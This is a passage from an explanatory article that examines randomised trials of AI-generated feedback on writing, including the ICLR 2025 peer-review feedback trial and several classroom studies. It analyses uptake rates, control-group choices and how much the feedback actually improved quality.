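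The researchers tested whether pupils who adopted more suggestions gained more. They compared essays while adjusting for differences between pupils, teachers and writing tasks, and found that each adopted suggestion went with an increase of about 0.005 in the teacher's assessment, whether the suggestion came from the model or a teacher. The adjustment rules out the explanation that diligent pupils both adopt more suggestions and write better, but the association could still arise because a pupil with a free afternoon adopts more suggestions and also makes more improvements unprompted.

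The published table gives no unit for that figure. If it is a proportion of the full scale, one adopted suggestion is worth half a point out of 100, and four would account for two points of the five-point rise. If it is in points, four would account for only 0.02 points. The first reading is more plausible given the other figures in the table, but even then most of the rise would have to come from something else, unless pupils typically adopted around ten suggestions.

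The platform also tracked six automatic measures of language, including range of vocabulary and variety of sentence structure, and all six rose after revision. But variety of sentence structure had no significant relationship with teachers' grades, and among pupils whose sentences were already the most varied, those who added more variety tended to improve less. A critic that encouraged every pupil to vary their sentences more could raise this measure while making some essays worse.

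Software can avoid some of these mistakes by reading the comment together with both versions of the text. A language model did this to count incorporated comments in a randomised trial at the ICLR conference.

### Whether it matters who seems to have written the feedback

Uptake could also depend on factors unrelated to the advice, such as whether the reviser trusts its author. If people ignored good comments because they believed a machine had written them, a low uptake rate would partly measure prejudice. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 273 trainee teachers in Germany.

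Each participant saw the same goal for a mathematics lesson, which was for pupils to recognise right-angled triangles and to understand Pythagoras's theorem. The researchers had built three faults into it, including two goals in one sentence. They then showed each participant one of 30 feedback messages, chosen at random. Experts, fellow students and the language model ChatGPT-4 had each written ten, using the same instructions. Participants guessed who had written their message, rated it, and rewrote the goal.

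Participants correctly identified the source of only 46% of the messages from students, 40% from experts and 36% from the language model, when random guessing would have given 33%. Even so, they rated the language model's messages as fairer and more useful when they thought a person had written them.

Those beliefs had no significant relationship with uptake. Only the quality of the feedback predicted how many suggestions participants implemented, in a model that also included who had written the message, whether the participant had guessed correctly, and how they had rated it. Raters had coded quality separately, using criteria such as specificity and whether the message included suggestions. A message's instructional content was associated with both how people rated it and what they did, but its tone was associated only with the ratings, which is another reason not to treat a positive rating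 as a sign that a comment was useful.

| Who wrote the feedback | Faults identified per message | Suggestions implemented per message | Uptake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.3 | 1.2 | 52% |
| Expert | 2.2 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Fellow student | 1.2 | 0.5 | 42% |

The uptake rates overstate how helpful the fellow students were compared with the experts. The students' rate was almost as high, but a student's message led to half as many corrections because it usually pointed out only one of the three faults. Because the researchers knew the faults in advance, the number of corrections is close to a measure of quality, at least for this one sentence. It leaves out any faults that participants noticed and fixed by themselves.

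The finding about beliefs is less certain than the one about quality. The researchers assigned the messages at random but not the beliefs, and the uptake model included only 160 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Participants were also working on someone else's lesson goal and were explicitly told to follow the feedback, not their own ideas. Even so, they implemented only about half of the suggestions. Writers who are free to ignore comments on their own work might be more influenced by who they think wrote them.

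## A randomised trial with 45,000 peer reviews

Most of the studies of student writing judged revisions closely but had no group that revised without feedback. A trial at ICLR, the conference that supplied GoodPoint's training data, had such a group, with more than 22,000 reviews. Before the 2025 conference, a language-model critic commented on researchers' reviews of submitted papers, and the reviewers could revise their reviews before the papers' authors saw them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports the results for 44,831 reviews. The trial gives strong evidence on uptake and much weaker evidence on quality.

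### How the trial worked

The work being revised in this trial was a peer review, so the reviser was the reviewer, and the critic suggested ways to improve the review. The critic looked for three faults: vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It wasn't meant to add new criticisms of the paper. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the suggestions, and the reviewer was free to ignore them, as Zou explained beforehand in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*.

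The critic consisted of five calls to the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls each read the paper and the review and independently drafted suggestions. A third merged the two lists, a fourth corrected errors and removed quibbles, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automatic tests then blocked suggestions that only praised the reviewer or repeated the review, or that addressed the paper's authors by mistake. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. Nearly all the suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific. The critic rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because to do so it had to be certain of the error and quote the passage that proved it.

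Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. Feedback would go to none of a paper's reviews in the first group, a randomly chosen half in the second, and all of them in the third. Across the three groups, this assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to serve as controls. Assigning whole papers let the team compare acceptance rates as well as reviews. The design could also have shown whether feedback to one reviewer affected the others on the same paper, but the published analysis combines all the control reviews.

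The critic ran an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, so that the reviewer could correct typing errors first. Reviewers then had until 12 November 2024 to make changes. Control reviewers could also make changes until then but received no suggestions.

A review counted as updated if its edit distance from the original was more than 5. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements, usually of single characters, that turns one text into another. For control reviews, the team counted only changes made at least an hour after submission, to match the delay in the feedback group. The rule excludes small corrections and changes to scores alone, but it doesn't measure how important a change is. Changing "this is novel" to "this is not novel" would not count as an update, because the edit distance is four, but correcting six typing errors would.

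### One trial, several uptake rates

Reviewers updated 5,031 (26.6%) of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 2,103 (9.4%) in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues describe the difference as roughly 17 percentage points.

Random assignment didn't create those two groups, however. The critic gave no feedback on 3,521 of the reviews selected for it, or 15.7%. (The paper's figure of 7.9% is a share of all reviews.) In 2,692 cases the critic found nothing to improve, and in 829 its suggestions failed the automatic tests. The control group still contains the equivalent reviews, including those in which the critic would have found nothing to improve. The people who wrote them may be more or less likely than others to return to a finished review.

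The intention-to-treat comparison includes all 22,467 selected reviews. Reviewers updated 5,031 of them, or 22.4%, which is 13 percentage points above the control group's rate. This difference is a minimum, because the team didn't count updates among the 3,521 selected reviews that received no suggestions. If reviewers updated those at the control group's rate, there were about 330 more updates, and the difference rises to 14.5 points. Chance can't plausibly explain either difference. But about 40% of the updates in the feedback group would probably have happened anyway.

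The trial also produced several other rates, depending on what one counts and divides by:

| What is counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Updated reviews that used at least one suggestion | Updated reviews that had received suggestions | 89% |
| Suggestions used (12,222) | Suggestions given to reviewers who updated (18,322) | 66.7% |
| Updated reviews (5,031) | Reviews that received suggestions (18,946) | 26.6% |
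| Updated reviews that used at least one suggestion | Reviews that received suggestions | 23.6% |
| Updated reviews (5,031) | Reviews selected for feedback (22,467) | 22.4% |
| Suggestions used (12,222) | All suggestions given (69,836) | 17.5% |

Only the last row is the uptake rate in the usual sense. The paper reports it as 17.7%, but its counts give 17.5%. The 89% covers only reviewers who had already decided to revise, so it is a poor measure of how many reviewers found the suggestions worth using.

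To count the suggestions that reviewers used, the team gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 the original review, the revised review and one suggestion at a time. An appendix compares the model's judgements with hand labels for 222 suggestions, although the blog post *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent* complains that the study never discusses how accurate the model was. The model counted 143 as used and the human labeller counted 132. Thakkar and colleagues rechecked the disagreements and decided that the model had been right in most of them. Correcting the total by the first hand labels would lower the uptake rate to about 16%, so the model's errors have little effect on the result.

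A bigger gap is that nobody knows how many of the 12,222 changes reviewers would have made unprompted. The team could have estimated this by generating suggestions for the control reviews and keeping them hidden. If control reviewers had made 2% of the changes in those hidden suggestions anyway, the suggestions reviewers did see would have caused about 15 or 16 percentage points of the 17.5% uptake rate.

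Uptake varied less by kind of suggestion than it did in code review. The team sorted the suggestions into five groups by subject, and uptake ranged from 14% for those about figures and formatting to 18% for those about theory or about extra analyses and references. Almost all the suggestions asked for more detail of some sort, so they may have been too similar for reviewers to have strong preferences.

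### Comparing revised reviews with their own first drafts

To test whether the revisions improved the reviews, Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version in 89% of cases. With 100 cases, the true rate for similar reviews is probably between 81% and 94%. The share of updated reviews that used a suggestion was also 89%, by coincidence.

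The team took those 100 reviews only from updated reviews whose writers had received three or four suggestions and used more than 60% of them, which meant at least two out of three or three out of four. The team chose this threshold because the average reviewer who updated had used about two-thirds of the suggestions, so the cases may be typical of updated reviews. However, reviewers updated fewer than a quarter of the reviews selected for feedback. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a summary on the conference's blog, Zou and Thakkar (2025) say that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases but don't explain how the team chose them, so a reader could easily take the figure to cover all reviews that received feedback.

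Choosing cases by uptake also prevents the comparison from showing whether higher uptake goes with greater improvement. To test that, raters would need to judge reviews whose writers used one in four suggestions as well as reviews whose writers used three in four.

The raters also compared each revision with its own first draft. Reviewers in the control group updated 2,103 reviews without any suggestions, and their changes seem substantial. Control reviews grew by an average of seven words. If all that growth came from the 9.4% that reviewers updated, each update added about 74 words, compared with 80 in the feedback group. Some of the growth probably came from edits in the first hour, and allowing for these lowers the control figure to about 54. The raters saw none of these revisions, but might have preferred them to their first drafts as often as they did in the feedback group.

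The published examples of suggestions that reviewers used vary in value, though all count equally towards uptake. One reviewer had objected that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. When asked why this mattered, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that had managed without it and described what the authors might add, which gave them something definite to work on. Another reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The critic pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked for results on Llama 3. The new question is clearer, but it may also have given the authors an experiment that nobody had thought necessary. A third reviewer had complained that a paper considered only one kind of visual task. The critic offered two sample questions about other tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word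 for word.

Zou had promised to survey authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewing of each paper), but the trial's paper reports no survey results. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) independently surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reviewers rated the feedback an average of 4.24 for usefulness, which isn't significantly different from the neutral score of 4, and 3.88 for being constructive.

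One interviewee had lengthened a review from about 200 words to 250 by adding a few sentences based on the suggestions, but didn't think the tool was very useful. Others said the suggestions were generic, or were requests for explanations they had already given. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they had less to gain or were more confident in their first judgement.

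These reviewers were not typical, since they had volunteered for a paid survey and 57% of them said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. If people who liked the feedback were more likely to take part, the average recipient may have had a lower opinion of it than they did. Still, their answers show that a reviewer can act on a suggestion without thinking it worthwhile.

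### Longer reviews and longer rebuttals

The trial's other results do compare everyone assigned to feedback with everyone assigned to the control group:

| Outcome | Control | Feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review after submission | 7 | 21 | +14 |
| Words in the authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | +48 (6%) |
| Words in the reviewer's replies to the rebuttal | 110 | 116 | +6 (5.5%) |
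| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% | +1.5 points |

The first three differences are statistically significant. The paper calls the first a 200% increase, but this refers to the growth in length after submission, not to the length of the review.

The difference in acceptance rate is not significant. The trial compared papers with no reviews selected for feedback with papers that had at least one, so the second group included many papers for which only half the reviewers might receive suggestions. If the three original groups were equal in size, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 3.3, so the trial can't rule out an effect that would matter to authors. A higher acceptance rate wouldn't be evidence of better reviews anyway, just as a higher merge rate wasn't for code.

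Length isn't a good measure of quality either. A reviewer can lengthen a review by naming a missing experiment or by pasting in two generic questions, and raters may reward both. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment that people tend to give longer reviews higher marks even when the extra text is padding. The same tendency could have raised the 89%, because the revised reviews were usually longer and the raters could see which version was longer, though they didn't know which came first.

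Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals as a sign of greater engagement, and suggest that clearer reviews allowed authors to answer more fully. That is plausible, but authors also write more when a reviewer asks for more. If every review in the feedback group drew a rebuttal, then at 48 extra words each, authors had to write and reviewers had to read about a million more words. Whether the extra work was worthwhile depends on whether the papers or the decisions improved. The trial didn't measure improvement in the papers, and the acceptance rate can't show whether the decisions were better.

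### Words per extra update

An average of 14 extra words per review sounds trivial, but most reviewers changed nothing. To estimate how much was added by the reviewers who updated because of the feedback, we can divide the effect on length by the effect on updating. Let Z be 1 for reviews selected for feedback and 0 for controls, let D be 1 if the reviewer updated the review, and let L be the number of words added. Then

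words per extra update = (E[L | Z = 1] − E[L | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]) = 14 / 0.13 ≈ 108.

With the larger estimate of the effect on updating, 14.5 points, the answer is about 97. So each extra update added roughly 100 words.

The ratio is meant to describe only compliers, the reviewers who updated because they were offered feedback. The published average of 80 words per updated review also includes reviewers who would have updated anyway. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the compliers' share of the whole group equals the effect of assignment on updating. This equality requires that the feedback didn't discourage anyone from making an update they would otherwise have made.

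The ratio also depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that being selected for feedback affects a review's length only by causing the reviewer to update it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls this a strong assumption whose plausibility researchers must argue case by case.

For reviewers who would never update, the assumption holds almost by definition, since a review that has changed by only a few characters can't have grown much. It is more doubtful for the 9.4% who would have updated anyway, because they also read the suggestions and may have written more as a result. If the feedback led each of them to add 30 more words, that would account for nearly three of the 14 words, and the estimate per extra update would fall from 108 words to about 86. We can't tell which estimate is right from the published averages, which don't separate the reviewers who needed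 prompting from those who didn't.

The rebuttals give a rough test of the assumption for a different outcome, and they cast some doubt on it. Authors never saw the suggestions, but if the feedback had affected rebuttals only through updated reviews, each extra update would have lengthened the rebuttal by 48/0.13, or about 370 words. That is nearly half the length of an average rebuttal, in response to about 100 extra words of review.

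Rebuttals to reviews that received suggestions but weren't updated were also longer than those in the control group, averaging 840 words against 807. This comparison isn't randomised, because it leaves out the reviewers who updated and the reviews that the critic considered good enough. But together with the 370 words, it suggests the feedback also worked in other ways. A reviewer who ignored a suggestion to be more specific may have remembered it when discussing the paper with the authors, who then wrote more in reply. Authors may also have written longer answers to all their reviewers when one asked more detailed questions.

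The same problem would affect an estimate of quality. Dividing a quality gain by the number of extra updates would give the wrong value for an update if the critique also helped or did harm in ways other than prompting updates.

### The comparison that would have settled it

The trial shows that offering these suggestions caused more reviewers to revise their reviews. It raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, among thousands of experts writing real reviews. The examples, the raters' preferences and the match between suggestions and changes suggest that many of those updates made the reviews clearer. But the trial doesn't show how much the feedback improved the average review.

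To find out, the team needed to show raters the control group's updates as well. Because of random assignment, the first drafts in the two groups should have been equally good on average, so any difference in average improvement would be the quality gain. Raters wouldn't have needed to look at the reviews that stayed the same, since their improvement was zero. If g₁ is the average improvement in an updated review in the feedback group and g₀ is the average in the control group, then

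quality gain per review = 0.224 × g₁ − 0.094 × g₀,

leaving aside the few updates that the team didn't count. Suppose updates in both groups improved reviews by one point on a seven-point scale. The gain would be 0.13 points per review. But reviewers who return to a review unprompted may do so because they have noticed a serious mistake. If their updates were worth two points each, while those in the feedback group averaged one, the gain would be less than 0.04 points. The 89% preference is compatible with either result.

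To estimate the effect on the share of reviews that improved, raters would have had to compare a random sample of updates from each group, regardless of how many suggestions the reviewers had used. With 300 updates from each group, the estimate would have been accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. That is six times as many comparisons as the two researchers made, but little work relative to a trial of 45,000 reviews.

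Ratings from the authors and area chairs who used the reviews, adjusted for length, would have been better still. A later trial at another conference, ICML, shows that this is feasible, though it tested rules about reviewers' use of language models, not feedback on their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small difference in area chairs' ratings halved after adjustment for length.

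## Trials with other revisers and other controls

The control reviewers in the ICLR trial could revise their reviews but received no feedback from the critic. Other trials have given their control groups an instruction to revise, a list of marking criteria or comments from a person. The choice of control matters because a trial measures only the effect of the difference between what its groups received.

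Suppose several hundred people write reports like the librarian's. A week later, the reports average 61 points if nobody contacted the writers, most of whom left their drafts alone. They average 64 if the writers were told to revise, 65 if the writers were also given the marking criteria, 66 if they were given general advice instead, and 68 if they were given a critique instead. A trial could truthfully report that the critique raised scores by seven, four, three or two points, depending on which group it used for comparison. The seven-point figure includes the benefit of returning to the draft at all, which a one-line reminder would have produced.

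### No contact

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI feedback on preprints, which are papers shared publicly before a journal publishes them. The team randomly divided 34,340 papers posted on the website arXiv in the first half of 2024 into two groups. Authors in one group received an email linking to a private page with a review of their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check, while those in the other group received nothing. The team left out 3,320 papers whose authors had posted new versions before the emails went out. This doesn't bias the comparison, because nobody had yet received any feedback.

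That left 31,020 papers. Over the next month, authors posted an average of 0.044 new versions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group. The difference of 0.005, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers, is a relative increase of 12.55%. This intention-to-treat effect is statistically significant, but because revisions were so rare, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25%. Nearly nine in ten of the revisions in the feedback group would have happened anyway.

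This is good evidence that the emails caused some authors to revise, but not that their papers improved. A new version counts the same whether it repairs a proof or adds an acknowledgement, and changes that authors saved for the journal don't count. Even if every extra revision improved a paper by one point on a ten-point scale, the average paper would gain only 0.005 points.

Wang and colleagues used software to compare the old and new versions of each paper and sort the edits into substantive changes and changes to language or formatting. The two groups made similar changes to language and formatting. The feedback group made somewhat more substantive changes, for example about ethics and novelty, but Wang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and the increases "directional", which usually means that they weren't statistically significant. The result suggests that authors did more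 than fix their grammar, but it doesn't show whether the new passages were good or whether the papers needed them.

The effect on revising was statistically significant among authors from countries where English isn't an official language, and among those with shorter careers or fewer influential papers, but not among their more advantaged peers. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback could make access to criticism more equal. That is plausible, but the less advantaged authors may have revised more because they had more to gain or because they were less confident about ignoring the comments.

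An email can also prompt a revision just by reminding authors of their paper. Sending the control group an email without feedback would have shown how much of the effect came from the reminder. The team didn't do this because authors might have dismissed such a message as spam, making it a poor comparison. They argue that a reminder alone is unlikely to explain the results, partly because authors in the feedback group used language models slightly more in papers they posted over the following year. But an email advertising AI feedback could have encouraged that even if the comments were useless. The team could also have sent a placebo message with some content, such as a general checklist for revising papers in the author's field.

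### An instruction to revise

If both groups revise, improvement that comes from the second attempt alone is not credited to the critic. Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, had 459 secondary school students write an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them. One group revised with comments from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in use now. According to a summary of the trial by Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, the control group received only a general instruction to revise.

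The feedback improved the revisions by d = 0.19, according to automated essay scoring. Students who received feedback rated it far more useful than the control group rated its instruction (d = 1.19), so a developer who relied on ratings would have greatly overestimated how much the feedback improved the essays.

The assessment company No More Marking had nearly 9,000 English primary pupils redraft a piece of creative writing after receiving a mix of human and AI feedback. The company's *Is AI feedback true but useless?* reports an improvement with an effect size of about 0.2, although only 64% of pupils scored higher the second time. There was no control group, so this figure, unlike the similar one from Meyer and colleagues, includes whatever pupils would have gained by trying again a couple of weeks later without feedback.

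Details of the control group can also get lost when researchers cite each other's work. In *The impact of generative AI on essay revisions and student engagement*, Lo, Wong and Chan (2025) report that AI feedback improved essays in their own randomised study of university students in Hong Kong. Reviewing earlier work, they write that the control group in the trial by Meyer's team received "non-AI feedback". If that were true, d = 0.19 would be the advantage of GPT-3.5 over another source of comments, which would be a much more impressive result.

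### The assessment criteria

Feedback usually tells writers both what a marker is looking for and how well their own text meets those criteria. Giving the control group the criteria lets researchers measure the effect of the second kind of information alone. Horbach, Laarmann-Quante and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Bringing Automatic Scoring into the Classroom*, with 112 pupils in Switzerland and Germany, aged 14 on average. The critic was a simple classifier that relied on the words in the text.

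Each pupil wrote an email in English asking a language school about its courses, then had five chances to revise it, one for each criterion. The control group saw only a description of the criterion. The feedback group also saw whether the classifier had marked the criterion as met, along with hints and example phrases. The table shows the percentage of emails that the classifier marked as meeting each criterion before and after revision.

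| Criterion | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Asks all the required questions | 93 → 95 | 82 → 92 |
| Suitable greeting and closing | 9 → 12 | 6 → 31* |
| Clear subject line | 44 → 47 | 37 → 47 |
| Introduces the writer and purpose, and says what reply is expected | 30 → 40 | 31 → 61* |
| Clear and suitable language | 4 → 7 | 6 → 8 |

An asterisk marks a significantly larger improvement than in the control group. The classifier that scored the emails had also chosen the feedback, so pupils could raise their scores by copying phrases it recognised. When a trained annotator rescored the emails by hand, only the improvement in greetings and closings remained significant. Even if feedback had no effect, testing five criteria would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. The study is therefore weak evidence that feedback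 helps more than knowing the criteria alone, though it was small and could easily have missed a real benefit.

The amount of editing followed a similar pattern in both groups, so it would have been a poor indicator of the difference in greetings. Pupils in the feedback group also relied heavily on the classifier's verdicts. After the first round, only those who had failed a criterion changed anything. This was risky because a pupil whose subject line wrongly passed had no reason to improve it, and the classifier and the annotator disagreed on 30% of the subject lines in the first drafts.

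### Feedback from people

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, asked whether AI could improve the comments that people already give. Their trial involved 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For each of two assignments, students wrote an essay, received comments from a teaching assistant and revised the essay.

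In one condition, the assistants used FeedbackWriter, a program built on GPT-4o. For each item in the marking scheme, it highlights the relevant sentences, assesses whether the essay meets the requirement and drafts a comment. The assistants could use, edit or ignore each draft. In the other, they wrote comments without AI suggestions. The team randomly assigned assistants and their classes to a condition for the first assignment, then swapped the conditions for the second. This crossover design can reduce the number of participants a trial needs.

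Revisions scored about five percentage points higher when the assistants had seen AI suggestions, after adjustment for the first draft and other differences. Lu and colleagues report this as d = 0.50, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points in each condition, so a five-point gain is an effect size of about 0.3, enough to reach only about the 62nd percentile. Lu and colleagues probably divided by the variation left after their statistical model accounted for differences between students, which is smaller.

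The scoring could also have favoured FeedbackWriter, because the team scored the essays with the same GPT-4o procedure that produced its suggestions. If GPT-4o wrongly decided that an essay didn't explain who bears the burden of a tax, the assistant could pass on the comment, the student could add a redundant sentence, and the score would rise. A human expert checked 60 essays against all 35 requirements and agreed with 84.6% of the model's judgements. This shows that the scores are reasonably accurate overall, but not that errors were equally common in both conditions. Experts could test this by scoring final drafts from each condition without knowing which was which.

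If the gain is real, it could have several causes. Assistants who used the program wrote more comments on first drafts, averaging 10.5 instead of 6.6 on the first assignment and 15.1 instead of 7.5 on the second. They also had every item in the marking scheme beside the essay, while assistants without AI had to open a separate spreadsheet. One said that having the items there made them less likely to miss something. A checklist without AI might have provided some of the same benefit. Assistants spent about as long on each essay with the program as without it, so it gave students more feedback but didn't save staff time.

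According to the paper's abstract, students also gained more when assistants adopted more AI suggestions. Each adopted suggestion about a mistake was associated with a revision score about half a point higher (p = 0.027). Unlike the comparison between conditions, this one wasn't randomised, because assistants chose which suggestions to adopt. A conscientious assistant may have adopted more of them and also written better comments. Essays with many easily corrected mistakes would also have attracted more suggestions and had more room to improve. The analysis adjusted for the quality of the first draft, but not for how easy its mistakes were to correct.

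Even if adopting suggestions did cause the gains, it would explain only part of them. Assistants adopted about four such suggestions per first draft, which would account for about two points. In the same statistical model, the AI condition had an advantage of about four points regardless of how many suggestions assistants adopted. Assistants said the program's judgements had helped them notice mistakes they would have missed. If they then wrote their own comments about those mistakes, a count of adopted suggestions would leave out that benefit.

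A similar field experiment, *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), randomly varied whether teaching assistants saw AI drafts of feedback. Experts rated the feedback itself, so the ratings don't show whether students could use it. The experts also compared only pairs in which both submissions had received feedback. If the drafts led assistants to comment on work they would otherwise have skipped, comments written with and without drafts wouldn't be fully comparable.

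### Generic comments as a placebo

A no-feedback control shows what a critique adds to revising alone, but not whether the critic needed to read the work. To test that, a control group could receive generic comments. The librarian might get a note saying that every report should have correct totals, survey sizes and short sentences, and some of this advice would happen to fit. Subtracting the note's effect from the critique's would give the value of tailoring comments to the report, apart from the effects of a reminder, someone's attention and general advice. If the note did almost as well, a library could save money by giving everyone the same one.

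Chen and colleagues describe a trial by Kinder's team in which 269 trainee teachers in Germany wrote about whether they agreed with a fictional teacher's assessment of a student. Some received comments from GPT-4 on their own answers, while the others all received the same expert explanation of the correct decision. That explanation was a more demanding comparison than general advice would have been. On a new case, those who had received tailored comments justified their decisions slightly better, but their decisions were no more accurate. They also wrote longer answers, and the effect on length was much larger than the effect on quality.

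Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, included a control even closer to a placebo, in which GPT-4 only restated the writer's note. A restatement contains no new arguments, but it still gives the writer a reason to reread the note. The study asked 893 people in the United States to write notes adding context to political posts, as users of the social network X do in Community Notes. GPT-4 then replied with counterarguments, supporting arguments or a restatement, and the participants revised their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the notes from before and after revision.

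The main analysis relates improvement to "feedback acceptance" instead of making the obvious comparison of average improvement in the three groups. Acceptance is defined as the similarity between the feedback and the revised note. A restatement already resembles the original note, so a writer who ignored it could still get a high acceptance score. Counterarguments start out less similar to the note, which could explain why they had the lowest acceptance scores.

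Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that counterarguments helped most when people engaged with them. But participants chose how much to engage, so those who engaged more may already have been better at revising. Among Democratic raters, the link between acceptance and improvement was also almost equally strong for counterarguments and supporting arguments.

The trial did randomise the stated source of the feedback, which the German study of lesson goals could not do. The researchers told about half of the participants that a human expert had written the feedback and the rest that it came from AI. This made no significant difference to acceptance. The result supports the earlier finding that beliefs about the source matter little, although acceptance is a weak measure here too.

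Researchers can also give everyone feedback and vary its style. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people write two emails and revise them with one of four AI assistants, assigned at random. One assistant had no special instructions, and the others were told to judge claims on their merits, to be mildly flattering or to be strongly flattering. People whose assistant was told to judge claims on their merits added an average of 15 words to their emails, compared with seven for those with the mildly flattering assistant. Yet final quality, scored by a model that wasn't shown which assistant each person had used, didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.959).

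Average scores rose in every group, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Since they rose almost as much with strongly flattering feedback, much of the improvement may have come from rereading and trying again. But the flattering assistants may also have made useful suggestions. The trial had no group that revised alone, so it can't separate these explanations.

### The designs side by side

| Trial | What the control group received | Measure of uptake or revision | Measure of quality | Who judged quality | Result |
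|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | New versions within a month | None | Nobody | 0.005 more versions per paper |
| Meyer and colleagues | Instruction to revise | None among the main outcomes | Essay score | Software | d = 0.19 |
| Horbach and colleagues | Marking criteria | Amount of editing | Five pass/fail criteria | The critic itself, then an annotator (blinding not stated) | Better on two criteria by software, one by hand |
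| Lu and colleagues | Comments from assistants without AI | Suggestions that assistants adopted | Score against the marking scheme | The model behind the suggestions | Reported d = 0.50 |
| Mohammadi and Yasseri | Restatement of the writer's note | Similarity between feedback and revision | Ratings of helpfulness | Separate participants | Main analysis relates quality to acceptance, which wasn't randomised |
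| Naveed and Fain | AI feedback in another style | Words added and amount of editing | Email score | Model, blind to group and draft | No significant difference |

The effect sizes can't be ranked, because each is relative to a different control. An effect of 0.3 over comments from trained assistants could be more impressive than 0.5 over no contact. None of the results includes an uptake rate in the usual sense, so the trials can't show whether a critic that raises uptake also raises quality.

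### Better revisions and more skilled revisers

A critique can improve a piece of work without making the reviser more skilled. The librarian can correct a total after reading a comment about it, then make the same kind of mistake in next month's report. To find out whether revisers have become more skilled, researchers need to give them a new task without a critique.

When students in the trial by Meyer and colleagues later wrote about a new topic, those who had received feedback did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance (d = 0.13, p = 0.259). The p-value implies that the true effect is plausibly between about −0.1 and 0.35. That range includes the 0.19 found for revisions, so the trial doesn't show that the benefit faded. *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence*, which describes an experiment with the same design and number of students,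 found that feedback had no significant overall effect on how accurately students judged their own writing.

The economics students took a test after submitting each revision, and Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions (p = 0.31). Their analysis adjusted for the quality of the final draft, which could hide any learning that came from revising better. The adjustment hardly matters here, because the five-point gain in revision quality, multiplied by the estimated relationship between revision quality and test scores, comes to less than half a point on the test. But the test was optional, and fewer students took it in the AI condition both times (71% against 78%, then 84% against 91%), so the test-takers in the two conditions may have differed.

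The lack of a difference is notable because FeedbackWriter's designers had tried to encourage learning by instructing the model to ask questions that would lead students to the answer without revealing it. Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice, since each requirement in the marking scheme gave them only about one chance to apply an idea.

Studies of programming students had similar results, with one exception. Chen and colleagues summarise a trial in which Zhou's team gave 129 students explanations of their errors from GPT-4 for the first half of each module, then withdrew them for the second half. A control group of 128 students received only the standard error messages. Students with the explanations submitted better programs, but almost all of the advantage disappeared once the explanations stopped. In Pankiewicz and Baker's trial, students who had used AI feedback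 scored no higher than others on a later test without it, but they finished in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the others. They may have learned to find errors faster, which their test scores didn't show.

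## The noise and cost of human revisers

A critique explains only a small part of why one person's revision is better than another's. Researchers therefore need many revisers, and people to rate their work, to find out whether the critic with the higher uptake also prompts better revisions.

### Where the noise comes from

Suppose several hundred people each revise a report with help from the same critic. Their revisions will vary for at least four reasons besides the content of the comments. Some first drafts were better than others, some writers are more skilled or try harder, some ignore the critique, and raters disagree. If these sources are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

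σ² = σ²(draft) + σ²(reviser) + σ²(response) + σ²(rater).

Cohen's d divides the effect by σ, so every variance term makes the same gain harder to detect. The response term, which comes from some writers acting on the critique and others ignoring it, is usually small. If half the writers respond and gain six points each, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6² = 9, out of a total variance of 225 when scores have a standard deviation of 15. The main effect of writers ignoring the critique is to halve the average gain, from six points to three.

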